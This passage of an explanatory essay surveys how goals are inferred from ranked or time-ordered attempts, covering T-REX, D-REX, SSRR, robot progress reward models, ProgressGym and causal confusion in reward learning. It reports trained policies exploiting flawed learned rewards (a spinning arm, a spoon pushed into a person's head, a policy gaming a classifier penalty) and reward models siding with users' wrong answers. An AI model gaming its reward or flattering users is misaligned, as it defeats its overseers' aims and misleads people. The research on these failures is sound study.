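where e is error, u is effort, and α and β are positive weights. Suppose the weights are equal, a gradient learner can adjust error and effort separately, and error starts four times as large in the model's units. The learner then reduces error four times as fast at the start.

People seem to care about effort in ordinary reaching. *An inverse optimization approach to understand human acquisition of kinematic coordination* cites an experiment by Berret and colleagues which suggested that people minimise a mixture of costs, with mechanical energy making up 40 percent on average and smoothness at the joints 35 percent. The task differed from the one with the robot's sideways push, so these figures don't show how much Huang's participants cared about effort, but they make it risky to infer from a slow start that effort was unimportant.

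An observer can also mistake a preference for a lack of skill. *Learning vs. minding* (Healy, Berniker and Ahmed, 2023) analysed data in which older adults made larger errors than younger ones when reaching against a force. Cancelling the force takes effort, so someone who had learned to predict it perfectly might still choose to let it push their hand off course a little. The larger errors therefore don't by themselves show that the older adults had learned less, though that would be the usual conclusion. Healy and colleagues fitted a model that estimates both how much of the force people had learned to predict and what they were trying to minimise in their movements.

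### Changing skills or changing goals

The tennis player's improvement in speed will slow as they approach the limit of their strength. Suppose the entry for speed in K falls from 10 to 0.1 while the entry for accuracy stays at 1. If the weights stay at (1, 1), speed at first improves ten times as fast as accuracy and later only a tenth as fast. An observer who thinks the two skills are always equally easy to improve will conclude that the player used to care about speed and now cares about accuracy.

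That explanation fits every attempt exactly. If the observer lets the weights change at every step, any invertible K will fit any record, because multiplying each observed change by the inverse of K always produces suitable weights. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that when the reward can vary, its ambiguity can arise at every time step. It therefore looks for the explanation with the fewest switches in reward. This would not help the observer of the tennis player, who has the wrong K and could explain the record with a single switch from speed to accuracy.

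People sometimes change what they are trying to do. In *Identification of Haptic Based Guiding Using Hard Reins*, people learned to lead a blindfolded person with a rigid rein. The guides' total muscle activation rose until about the tenth trial and fell over the last ten. The paper suggests that the guides may have prioritized another aspect of control first and saving effort later.

However, a fixed goal could produce the same rise. Suppose a guide gives good guidance a weight of 1 and ease a weight of 0.5, but the two conflict early on, so K has 1s on its diagonal and −0.8 elsewhere. Guidance then improves at a rate of 0.6 while ease gets worse at 0.3. If practice removes the conflict and the −0.8s become zeros, ease starts to improve at 0.5, even though the guide's priorities never changed.

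Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the true reward stays fixed and only the learner's estimate of it changes. So when their film viewer shifts from comedies to thrillers, the viewer must be learning about a lasting taste. The model could not represent a real change in taste.

### What mice learn and what they want

Neuroscientists have some of the best data on this problem because they can record thousands of choices by one animal and control its rewards. In *Inferring learning rules from animal decision-making* (2020), Ashwood, Roy and colleagues studied 13 mice that earned water by turning a wheel to report which side of a screen showed a pattern. They described each mouse's policy with two numbers, its sensitivity to the pattern and its bias towards one side, and fitted several learning rules to 78,000 choices. They assumed the goal, setting the reward at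 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a mistake.

REINFORCE, a standard gradient rule, accounted for 30 percent of the changes in policy on average when bias and sensitivity shared one learning rate. Allowing separate learning rates and an adjustment to the reward raised this to 92 percent. In every mouse, bias had a higher learning rate than sensitivity. Different rates like these would mislead an observer who had worked out K from the task alone. If A is a diagonal matrix of learning rates, the change in Φ becomes approximately GᵀAG·w. Rates of 10 and 1 can therefore reproduce the tennis player's lopsided progress even when both skills respond equally to practice.

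The adjustment to the reward is harder to interpret. It replaces the reward r with r − β, and the fitted β was often negative. If β is −0.5, a correct answer counts as 1.5 and a mistake as 0.5, so the mouse becomes more likely to repeat either. This could be a quirk of how mice learn, or a choice might give the mice something besides water. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities because the researchers fixed the goal in advance. Their simulations also showed that separating learning from random drift depends crucially on choosing the right learning rule.

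*Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks* (Liu, Geadah and Pillow, 2025) replaced the formula for the learning rule with a neural network. The network predicted mouse choices outside its training data better than REINFORCE did. After mistakes, the inferred rule changed the policy in a way that lowered accuracy, and it made larger changes after a run of rewarded choices. Liu and colleagues call the problem under-constrained because different versions of the model can fit the choices about equally well. They too assumed that the reward was known. If it were unknown, a network this flexible could compensate for a wrong guess about the goal.

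Some evidence suggests that the gradient model is a reasonable starting point. *Inferring learning rules during de novo task learning* found that rules resembling gradient steps were better at describing how mice learned a new task than classical temporal-difference rules, which learn by predicting future rewards. Geadah and Pillow (2025), in *Inferring single-animal learning objectives in mice decision-making*, infer the objective that drives learning from the record of a single mouse. Their description improved when they included forgetting, which affects how the mouse's behaviour changes but is presumably not something the mouse wants.

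*Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) instead allowed the goal to change. It analysed mice exploring a maze with 127 locations. It modelled the reward as a mixture of maps, such as one that gave a high reward for reaching water and one for returning home, and let the mixture vary over time. Thirsty mice valued water most when they entered, but after about six seconds they valued home more. The method predicted new runs much better than methods with a fixed reward.

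But it assumes that the mouse already chooses nearly optimally, with some randomness, for whatever it wants at that moment. The procedure for selecting similar runs also left out roughly the first 25 by each mouse, and the researchers say they were not trying to describe learning. The changes they found happen within a run, as a mouse drinks or gets tired, not over weeks of practice. Because the studies of learning rules let only skill change, and the maze study only the goal, none of them can show how much of an improvement comes from each.

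An observer who can intervene may do better. A tennis coach could ask the player to practise for speed alone, which sets w to (1, 0). The changes in speed and accuracy would then equal the first column of K multiplied by the learning rate. Practising for accuracy alone would give the second column in the same way. The coach could then let the player practise freely and use the resulting changes to solve for the player's own weights. But each round changes the player's skill, and therefore K. The rounds would have to be short enough to keep K almost the same, and short rounds produce small improvements that are hard to measure.

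## Using the order of attempts as the ranking

Ranking attempts takes a judge who has time to compare them and knows enough about the goal to do it well. An observer with hundreds of recordings and no judge can instead sort them by something easy to measure, such as the date, and treat the result as a ranking. Some pairs will be in the wrong order, and the harm depends on which pairs as well as how many.

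### Later is better

Brown and colleagues tried the simplest version of this on their simulated robots. They gave T-REX the same recordings as before, but ranked them in the order PPO had produced them. The figures below are the distances the robots covered.

| Robot and recordings used | Best attempt | T-REX with true ranking | T-REX with order in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 |
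| HalfCheetah, worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| Hopper, worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| Hopper, worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

Ranking the attempts by time did better than the true ranking in four of the eight tests and worse in the other four. Both rankings beat the best attempt in every test except the last, where both did badly.

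PPO suits this method unusually well because it learned only from the true reward and changed its policy a little at a time. Its performance never dropped because of fatigue or a long experiment with a different gait. Brown and colleagues also used the true returns to choose the recordings, since each set contains the worst of the 100 that PPO produced. Those probably came mostly from early in training, when PPO was still improving. A record that continued after PPO had levelled off would contain many pairs whose order in time had nothing to do with quality.

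### Random and systematic errors

Brown and colleagues tested how many ranking mistakes T-REX could tolerate by ranking the nine worst Hopper attempts correctly and then swapping neighbours at random. T-REX performed fairly well until about 15 percent of the pairs, or about 5 of 36, were in the wrong order.

They also paid online workers to compare videos of the Atari playthroughs. Six workers judged each pair, and the majority view became the label. Brown and colleagues report that between 63 and 88 percent of these labels were correct, although their detailed results give 58.6 percent for one game, Enduro. T-REX still beat the best attempt in five of the eight games. On Beam Rider, where only 63 percent of the labels were right, it scored 3,457, slightly more than with the true ranking. On Enduro, its score fell from 587 to almost zero.

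Random swaps in the ranking are mild errors. They mostly affect attempts of similar quality, and no simple reward function would explain them, so they tend to cancel out. Errors with a common cause, however, can favour a particular wrong goal.

Suppose a tennis player who cares only about speed practises on five afternoons and serves ten times on each. The first serve each afternoon is 5 km/h faster than the first serve the afternoon before. But as the player tires, the elbow drops another centimetre with each serve, which takes 1 km/h off the speed. Ranking each of the 50 serves above all earlier ones puts 265 of the 1,225 pairs in the wrong order, about 22 percent.

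A reward function that gives 1 point for each km/h of speed and 1.2 points for each centimetre the elbow drops fits all 1,225 pairs, although the player's true goal does not. Under this function, each serve scores 0.2 more than the previous one on the same afternoon, and the first serve of an afternoon scores 3.2 more than the last serve of the afternoon before. A machine that optimised it would drop its elbow as far as possible, because each extra centimetre loses 1 point for speed and gains 1.2 for the drop. Recording more afternoons like these would only add evidence for the wrong goal.

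Fatigue is only one cause of such errors. If a player tries a new grip for a month and then gives it up, the serves made with that grip rank above earlier, better ones. A relapse after an injury has a similar effect. Habits can also drift for no reason, so a player who gradually starts standing further to the left will seem to want to stand there.

### Making attempts worse on purpose

D-REX avoids the problem of dates by producing its own bad attempts. It starts with a few unranked demonstrations and trains a policy to copy them. It then adds noise by making the policy take a random action with probability ε. For each Atari game, Brown and colleagues used five values of ε from 0.02 to 1 and recorded 20 attempts at each. They ranked every attempt above all those with more noise, used T-REX to fit a reward function to this ranking, and trained a new policy on that reward with PPO.

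The ranking is correct if the copy is better than random and gets steadily worse as noise increases. Brown and colleagues support this by counting mistakes. If the copy chooses the best action with probability β, and there are many possible actions, the expected number of mistakes in an attempt of T steps is

T · (1 − β(1 − ε)).

With T = 1,000 and β = 0.8, the copy makes 200 mistakes without noise, 600 when ε is 0.5 and 1,000 when ε is 1. In the reported tests, average scores did fall almost steadily as noise increased.

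D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, including both simulated robot tasks. Its return was 2,072 on Hopper, compared with 1,168 for the best demonstration, and 973 on HalfCheetah, compared with 188. As with T-REX, these results are from the best of three training runs. The table gives the Atari results. Its last column comes from a control experiment in which PPO received a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive.

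| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | Reward for staying alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,583.5 |
| Breakout | 59 | 94.7 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 134 | 247.9 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,543.8 | 17,073.8 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,122.5 | 624 |

An agent rewarded only for staying alive uses no information from the demonstrator, yet it beat the best demonstration in three games. Beating the demonstrator in those games is therefore weak evidence that D-REX inferred what the demonstrator wanted. Its results in Enduro and Seaquest are more convincing, because it learned to play both games even though a player can stay alive in them indefinitely by doing nothing.

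Brown and colleagues also helped D-REX by adding four recordings of a player doing nothing and ranking them last. Without these, the agent trained with PPO sometimes stayed at the start screen and collected a stream of small rewards.

Random actions disrupt bad habits as well as skills. If the tennis player always serves with a low elbow, random movements will sometimes raise it. The least noisy serves will then have the lowest elbows, and D-REX will tend to reward a low elbow even if it slows the ball.

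Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, object that D-REX uses the order of the noise levels but not their size. Take three attempts with returns r₁, r₂ and r₃, in order of increasing noise. For any given gap between r₁ and r₃, the loss is smallest when

r₂ = (r₁ + r₃)/2.

Noise levels of 0, 50 and 100 percent therefore lead to the same returns as levels of 0, 1 and 100 percent, although an attempt with 1 percent noise should be nearly as good as one with none. The theorem assumes that training can set each return freely. Training a network is more constrained, because attempts with 0 and 1 percent noise pass through almost the same states and so get almost the same rewards. I therefore expect the effect to be weaker in practice.

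Chen and colleagues then measured what noise does to performance in five Atari games and five robot tasks. The results followed an S-shaped curve,

σ(η) = c / (1 + e^(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀,

where η is the noise level and c, k, x₀ and y₀ are fitted to each task. The curve accounted for 99.6 percent of the variation on average, compared with 81.2 percent under D-REX's assumption.

Their method, SSRR, first uses an existing form of inverse reinforcement learning to get a rough reward function and policy from the demonstrations. It then adds noise to the policy, scores the resulting attempts with the rough reward function, and fits the curve to those scores. Finally, it trains a new reward function whose total for each attempt matches the curve.

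On three simulated robots, the reward functions learned by SSRR had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 with the true one, compared with 0.85, −0.02 and 0.62 for D-REX. Policies trained with SSRR earned 2.6 to 3.3 times the return of the best demonstration. But for both methods, Chen and colleagues trained the policy on whichever of five learned reward functions best matched the true one, and an observer who did not know the true reward could not have made that choice.

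They also taught a robot arm a topspin table-tennis shot from five mediocre demonstrations. Its returns were 32 percent faster than the demonstrator's, but this comparison includes only successful shots, and a quarter of its shots failed.

SSRR still depends on the rough reward function for the height of its curve, and the method that produces that function assumes the demonstrator was close to optimal. Adding noise also produces only some kinds of poor performance. *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021), a follow-up by the same group, points out that a robot moving backwards earns even less than one acting at random.

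### Progress within one attempt

A successful attempt usually gets closer to its goal over time, so an observer can also rank the moments within it. T-REX does this indirectly, because the clip it takes from the higher-ranked Atari playthrough never starts earlier than the clip from the lower-ranked one. A reward function that simply rose with time would therefore label every pair correctly, except those whose clips start at the same point, even if the playthroughs were ranked at random.

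This may partly explain why T-REX still worked on Beam Rider despite so many wrong labels. Enduro was the only game in which Brown and colleagues compared whole, thinned-out playthroughs instead of short pieces, and the workers' labels did the most damage there. But Enduro also had the least accurate labels, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

Robotics researchers now train reward models on the order of frames in a video. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains one on more than a million recordings of people and of 21 kinds of robot. In a successful attempt with T frames, the target for frame t is t/T, so the middle frame counts as half finished. If a robot fumbles for the first half of the video and then completes the task quickly, the target still rises to one half while it fumbles.

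Liang and colleagues tested what the model learned from frame order alone, then added other kinds of training. The scores below, which can range from −1 to 1, come from scenes outside the training data, some with kinds of robot the model had never seen.

| Training | Match with frame order in successful attempts | Match with true order of failed, partly successful and successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
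| Frame order only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Also comparisons between videos | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Also recorded failures | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The first model was almost as good as the others at tracking elapsed time, but much worse at distinguishing success from failure. If there were no ties, a score of 0.31 would mean ranking about 66 percent of pairs correctly, and 0.64 would mean 82 percent. Training with the full model's rewards raised a real robot's success rate on one task from 20 to 85 percent, compared with 55 percent for a rival reward model.

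When recorded failures are scarce, researchers can play part of a successful video backwards and treat it as lost progress, as Liang and colleagues did for some of their comparisons. But a reversed video of a robot picking up a bottle shows the robot setting it down gently, which looks nothing like dropping it.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, collected 3,156 recordings of robots handling parcels and medicine bottles, 263 of which contain a real mistake followed by a recovery. People marked the stages of each task and the frames in which something went wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that testing a model against frame order penalises it for correctly predicting a setback, so they tested theirs against targets that fall during mistakes. These targets still depend partly on time, because they rise in a straight line within each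 stage unless there is an error.

*Event2Reward* (2026) trains its model to recognise whether progress has recently risen, stalled or fallen. *ViVa* (2026) still bases its target on time, using the fraction remaining, but adds a penalty of 1 to every frame of a failed attempt. This separates failure from success, but a robot that does everything right until it drops the bottle at the end gets the penalty from the first frame. According to the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), progress depends on the history of the task and is not directly visible in a frame.

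### Centuries as attempts

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, applied a similar idea to moral history. They worry that AI systems trained on present-day opinions will entrench present-day moral mistakes, and propose that the systems learn how values have changed. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century and trained 18 language models, two for each century. They then used each model's answers to a questionnaire to score it on 19 dimensions of value.

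One of their tests asks an algorithm to follow these values from century to century, and another asks it to anticipate later ones. The simplest algorithm just adopts the latest century's preferences. The others extrapolate by solving

∇ᴹω̃ = 0,

where ω̃ stands for the predicted preferences and ∇ᴹ means taking the difference between successive centuries M times. When M is 2, this continues a straight line. If one century prefers answer B to answer A, recorded as −1, and the next prefers A to B, recorded as +1, the prediction for the century after is +3. When M is 1, the formula as written repeats the latest century, although Qiu and colleagues also describe M as the order of the polynomial, which would make M = 1 the straight line.

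The M = 1 version did not come first in any test. In the prediction test, M = 2 beat simply following by 29.5 to 23.3 when the models learned through a separate reward model, but lost by 30.1 to 31.7 when they learned through DPO. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory, and the results don't yet show that extrapolation helps.

Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as strictly value-neutral, with no prior assumption about the direction of moral progress. But the prediction test gives an algorithm more credit for matching centuries further in the future. This scoring favours no direction in advance, but it counts whatever direction history took as progress. In their own data, attention to religion peaks in the sixteenth century and then drops sharply. An algorithm that scored well in one period by predicting more attention to religion would have to predict less in another to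 keep scoring well, and both changes would count as progress.

The record is also narrow. In all but one of the main sources, about 95 percent or more of the text is in English. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge the lack of cultural diversity and the models' limited ability to reflect historical trends. They also note that learning from data may only amplify existing moral ideas, while some moral progress came from new ones.

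### When change counts as improvement

Even one person's moral judgments can change for bad reasons. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people over three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. When the same pair came up again, people changed their answer about 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. Some considered fewer factors as the sessions went on, which could reflect a clearer view of what matters or just less effort. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue, but choices alone often don't show why a person changed their answer.

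Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population that uses AI heavily and warn that systems which never adapt could lock in that population's values. This is a good reason to let AI systems respond to changing values, but it doesn't show that later values are better. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that even if there are objective moral facts, their existence gives no method for inferring the correct values from people's behaviour.

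We can trust the order in time with PPO because the true reward drives the changes. The same reasoning applies, less reliably, to a person who practises with a steady goal and clear feedback. Argument and experience cause some of the changes in values over centuries, but so do conquest, migration and who gets to publish.

An observer can also test the assumption that later attempts are better with a few real judgments. If a coach compared the first and last serves of each afternoon, the coach would find the last one slower on all five afternoons, even though ordering by time ranks most pairs in the record correctly. It is much harder to find someone to judge between the thirteenth and twenty-first centuries, because everyone alive today grew up with recent values.

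## When the reward latches on to something incidental

An observer can infer the wrong goal when ranking attempts by date puts some pairs in the wrong order, but also when every comparison is correct. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who wants a robot arm to pick up a box large enough to store toys. In every comparison the large box is red and the small one is blue, and the person always chooses the large one. A reward function based on redness fits all these choices, but it would rank a small red box above a large blue one.

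This is *causal confusion*, in which the learned reward function predicts preferences from features that merely accompany quality. Some of these features rise with quality because the learner's skills are linked, as with the tennis player's faster and louder serves. Others rise with it because of how people collected the attempts, or because success in the task happens to involve them.

### High accuracy and bad policies

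*A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of the problem. It describes the problem with a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Causal features, such as the amount of food that reaches a person's mouth, have an arrow to the true reward, which in turn has an arrow to the judge's preference. Nuisance features, such as the angle of a robot's elbow, have no arrow to the true reward but may still vary with quality in the recorded attempts. Some causal features may be hidden from the reward network even though they affect the judge's preference. Labelling noise also has an arrow to the preference, so the judge sometimes picks the worse attempt. The network's training data contains the visible features and the preferences but not the arrows.

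The study used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In the other two, a robot arm either feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on the person's arm. Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on the true reward, then made it act at random between 0 and 100 percent of the time, as D-REX does with its copy of the demonstrator. Their largest record had 324 attempts, and they labeled all 52,326 pairs using the true returns. They trained a reward network on these pairs, then trained a policy on the network's output for a million steps.

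| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

The learned reward functions ordered more than nine in ten unseen pairs correctly, yet two of the three policies almost always failed. Increasing the record from 780 pairs to 52,326 raised success in feeding from 5.7 to 60.3 percent, but in scratching only from 0 to 1.3 percent. The number of pairs exaggerates the evidence, since a ranking of 324 attempts gives at most 323 independent constraints. But the record included the expert's own attempts, without added noise, so these failures have a different cause from the one on the climbing path, where the learner was too weak to show what it was aiming at.

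A policy can also fail because the search for a high return went badly, even if the learned reward is right. To check whether this had happened, Tien and colleagues calculated how much learned reward each policy earned. If the search had failed, the policy trained on the true reward should have earned more than the failing policies, but it earned less.

| Task | Learned reward earned by the policy trained on it | Learned reward earned by the policy trained on the true reward |
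|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch scratching | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The optimiser had therefore found what the learned reward valued, and a better search would not have led back to the expert's behaviour.

HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner, gave a different result. Under the reward learned from the largest record, the policy trained on the true reward scored 816 and the policy trained on the learned reward scored 191, so the search missed a higher-scoring policy. Tien and colleagues attribute the different result to HalfCheetah's simple goal, since it depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received directly. T-REX's success with HalfCheetah is therefore weak evidence about tasks with more complicated goals.

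### Spinning arms and misplaced spoons

To find the source of each failure, Tien and colleagues changed one input slightly and measured how the network's output changed. In Reacher, the output rose a little with the speed of one joint, and the trained arm spun instead of going to the target.

The feeding robot moved its spoon into the person's head, past it and behind it. The network had received the spoon's position relative to the mouth as signed numbers. Suppose three attempts end with the spoon 20, 10 and 2 cm in front of the mouth, recorded as −20, −10 and −2. A reward function that penalises distance gives these same values, and so does one that returns the signed number. If the spoon goes 10 cm past the mouth, the first function gives −10 and the second gives +10. The network had learned something close to the second, whereas a correct reward function would have begun to fall once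 the spoon passed the mouth.

The spoon's position is a causal feature, so removing every nuisance feature would not have fixed this fault. The network used the position in the wrong way, and the record contained too little information to correct it.

In simpler experiments, the reward was learned from 2,000 comparisons as a weighted sum of features. With only two or three hand-picked causal features, the robot succeeded in 99.7 percent of feeding attempts and 90.7 percent of scratching attempts. Success dropped as Tien and colleagues added ordinary sensor readings, even though the causal features were still available. Of these readings, force consistently got a large weight, probably because successful attempts involved touching the person and most failed ones did not. One robot then pressed its spoon against the person's head, and another pressed the scratching tool against its own base.

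### What makes the confusion worse

Tien and colleagues compared learned rewards with the true one using EPIC, a distance that is unaffected by harmless differences such as scale and potential shaping. A distance of zero means two reward functions are equivalent. The researchers measured it separately on states from the recorded attempts and on states that came up while a policy was training. The figures are comparable only within each pair of rows.

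| Reward function | Distance from true reward, recorded states | Distance from true reward, states met in policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Correct labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Some wrong labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| All causal features visible | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Some causal features hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |

The larger network and the network trained with labelling errors were each closer to the true reward on the recorded states but further from it on the new ones. Anyone choosing between reward functions by their accuracy on the recorded states would have picked the worse one both times. Larger networks did not always do harm, though. In the feeding task, performance rose steadily with network size when the network had the largest record.

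Tien and colleagues also used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to estimate how far policy training moved the robot away from the recorded states. In the scratching task, the divergence was 18.7 with nuisance features and 8.6 without. Labelling errors and nuisance features made each other's effects worse. In the feeding task, errors raised the divergence from 4.7 to 13.2 with nuisance features, but only from 7.0 to 8.0 without them. In Reacher, where just under 3 percent of the labels were wrong, a larger record with the same share of errors seemed to make performance worse.

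Hiding causal features had the largest effect, raising the divergence in feeding from 4.7 to 45.7. Without information about how much food had reached the mouth, the network rewarded the robot for bringing the spoon close to the mouth, and the robot did so without keeping the food on the spoon. This fault was at least visible on the recorded states.

A network can also fail to learn a causal feature that it could in principle compute from its inputs. Scratching requires contact with the right spot, movement between contacts and limited force. The network received all of these measurements but did not combine them correctly. When Tien and colleagues added a single indicator for a successful scratch, performance rose sharply.

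### Why held-out accuracy misses the fault

Researchers usually test a reward function on comparisons that they kept out of training. These come from the same process as the training data, so an incidental correlate predicts both equally well. Suppose quality and an incidental feature are jointly normal across attempts, with correlation ρ. A reward function that uses only the incidental feature will order a random pair correctly with probability

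1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

For a correlation of 0.99 this is 95.5 percent, about the same as the robots' test scores, although the function ignores the goal completely.

Policy training breaks the correlation between force and feeding. The two went together in the record because an expert who was trying to feed the person produced both, but a policy trained to increase force can do so without delivering any food. As with T-REX, the optimiser can find attempts that score highly but are unlike anything in the test set.

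An obvious remedy is to keep the policy close to the recorded states. Tien and colleagues tried penalizing it for leaving them, using a classifier trained to tell old states from new ones. The policy learned to exploit the classifier as well, and performance got worse. They also ran 50 rounds in which they collected ten new attempts from the latest policy, labelled them, and updated both the reward and the policy. Test error stayed low, but the policy still performed poorly. Surprisingly, 500 attempts showing the policy's actual behaviour did not help more, which suggests that adding correct comparisons is not always enough.

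### Calm water and a better choice of comparisons

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces Confusing Minigrid, a benchmark of six small grid tasks designed to produce such failures with little compute. In three of the tasks, an agent has to reach a goal square while carrying a glass of water, which ripples as the agent moves and settles when it stops. In attempts that go straight to the goal and stop there, calm water predicts success. But the agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere. In the other three tasks, the incidental feature is position or colour. For example, the key the agent has to fetch is usually yellow in training but can be any colour in the test.

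Chen, Toyer and Shkurti limited low-return attempts to a tenth of the record, because people avoid serious failures in practice. Attempts that stop in the wrong place are good evidence that calm water is not the goal, so having fewer of them probably makes the learner more likely to confuse the two.

Their method, IMPEC, keeps a ranked list of attempts. It uses a Bayesian neural network, which represents uncertainty about its own weights, to find the attempt whose place in the ranking would reveal the most about the reward. The judge compares this attempt with others in the list until its place is clear, and the method infers the remaining comparisons.

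| Task | Average return, ordinary preference learning | Average return, IMPEC |
|---|---|---|
| Empty grid | 12.90 | 18.13 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.17 | 11.78 |
| Lava | 8.70 | 17.65 |
| Lava, goal position changes | 3.51 | 7.21 |
| Fetch a key | 10.60 | 11.52 |
| Go to a door | 1.58 | 1.67 |

Both methods were allowed the same number of comparisons. With only five runs per task, the improvement was statistically significant at the 5 percent level in just one task, lava with a changing goal position. The averages depend mostly on how many runs learn the wrong goal. In a separate test, 2 of 25 IMPEC runs failed, compared with 6 of 25 for ordinary preference learning, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). IMPEC failed three times without the inferred comparisons, so they may contribute little, as expected given that they already follow from the ranking.

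More data also helped ordinary preference learning. Its results became as consistent as IMPEC's when it had 1,500 comparisons, five times as many as IMPEC used in total.

### Length, confidence and agreement

The reward models that score language models' answers have the same weakness. Preferred answers are often longer, better formatted or more agreeable than rejected ones, so a reward model can learn to use any of these features as a shortcut for judging quality.

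Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models. For each school mathematics question, they generated a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a wordier version of the correct one. The oldest model did no better than chance at choosing concise correct answers over wrong ones, but it usually chose the wordy correct ones. Several newer models were instead worse at recognising a correct answer when it was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

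The models also penalised expressions of uncertainty, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent when a correct answer began with one. Agreement with the user was a larger problem. When Fein and colleagues added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that each reward model could answer correctly, the models favoured the user's wrong answer between 24 and 63 percent of the time.

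Test sets can contain the same shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for surface features in RewardBench 2, a widely used set of comparisons for testing reward models. Length and formatting were the main signs of a rejected answer in one of the benchmark's six parts, while the search found no reliable surface feature in another. A model could therefore earn part of its score on some kinds of question without judging the content.

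### Training on interventions

If length and quality rise together in the data, a researcher can separate them by changing one and leaving the other alone. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identifies a suspected shortcut, inserts it into the rejected answer, checks that the preferred answer is still better, and retrains the reward model on the new pair. This approach depends on identifying the shortcut first.

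*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a training method meant to avoid the need to list the shortcuts. Crome uses a language model to identify attributes that make an answer good, such as accuracy or relevance, and to rewrite answers so that one of these attributes gets better or worse. It then trains the reward model to prefer the better version. Crome also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question. Two answers about volcanoes are equally useless as replies to a question about tax, so Crome trains the reward model to score them equally, however much they differ in length or style.

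With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, Crome raised average accuracy on the original RewardBench from 81.2 to 87.8 percent. An earlier method that also added artificial pairs reached 82.5 percent. Crome's largest gains over that method were in safety and reasoning. When the test answers contained changes that should not matter, such as paraphrasing or irrelevant code, Crome still lost about a fifth of its accuracy, only slightly less than the earlier method did. In one version, it was also worse than the earlier method on difficult chat questions.

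The theorem behind Crome assumes that changing a causal attribute does not change the incidental ones. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption often fails in practice, since making an answer clearer may also make it longer. The unrelated questions help with this problem, but the method still depends on a language model to determine what counts as quality, which adds information that the original comparisons did not contain.

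*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes the network instead of the answers. It splits the network's internal description of an answer into two parts and calculates the reward from only one. A second predictor is trained to recover the preference from the other part, and training also adjusts the description to make this predictor fail.

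To test it, they added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 percent of the preferred answers and 20 percent of the rejected ones. They then tested the reward models on pairs in which both answers were equally likely to have the phrase. Compared with training on unaltered data, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model and 1.7 points for theirs. Policies trained with their reward model also solved 74.0 percent of mathematics problems, compared with 67.8 percent for policies trained with the ordinary one.

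It is unclear why the method ignored the phrase. In the altered training data, the phrase alone identifies the preferred answer 80 percent of the time, better than the ordinary model's 71 percent accuracy on unaltered test pairs. Nothing in the preferences marks the phrase as incidental, so the result must depend partly on how the method compresses answers or on what the network had already learned. If every preferred answer had the phrase and no rejected answer did, preferences alone could not show that it was irrelevant.

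The judge can also supply the missing information. Hwang and colleagues ask for a short reason with each choice, such as "because it picks up the large box". Their method turns the reason into a direction in the network's internal space and trains the network so that differences along that direction mainly account for the choice. When the incidental correlations changed, the resulting reward functions were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those from other methods.

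### When one shortcut replaces another

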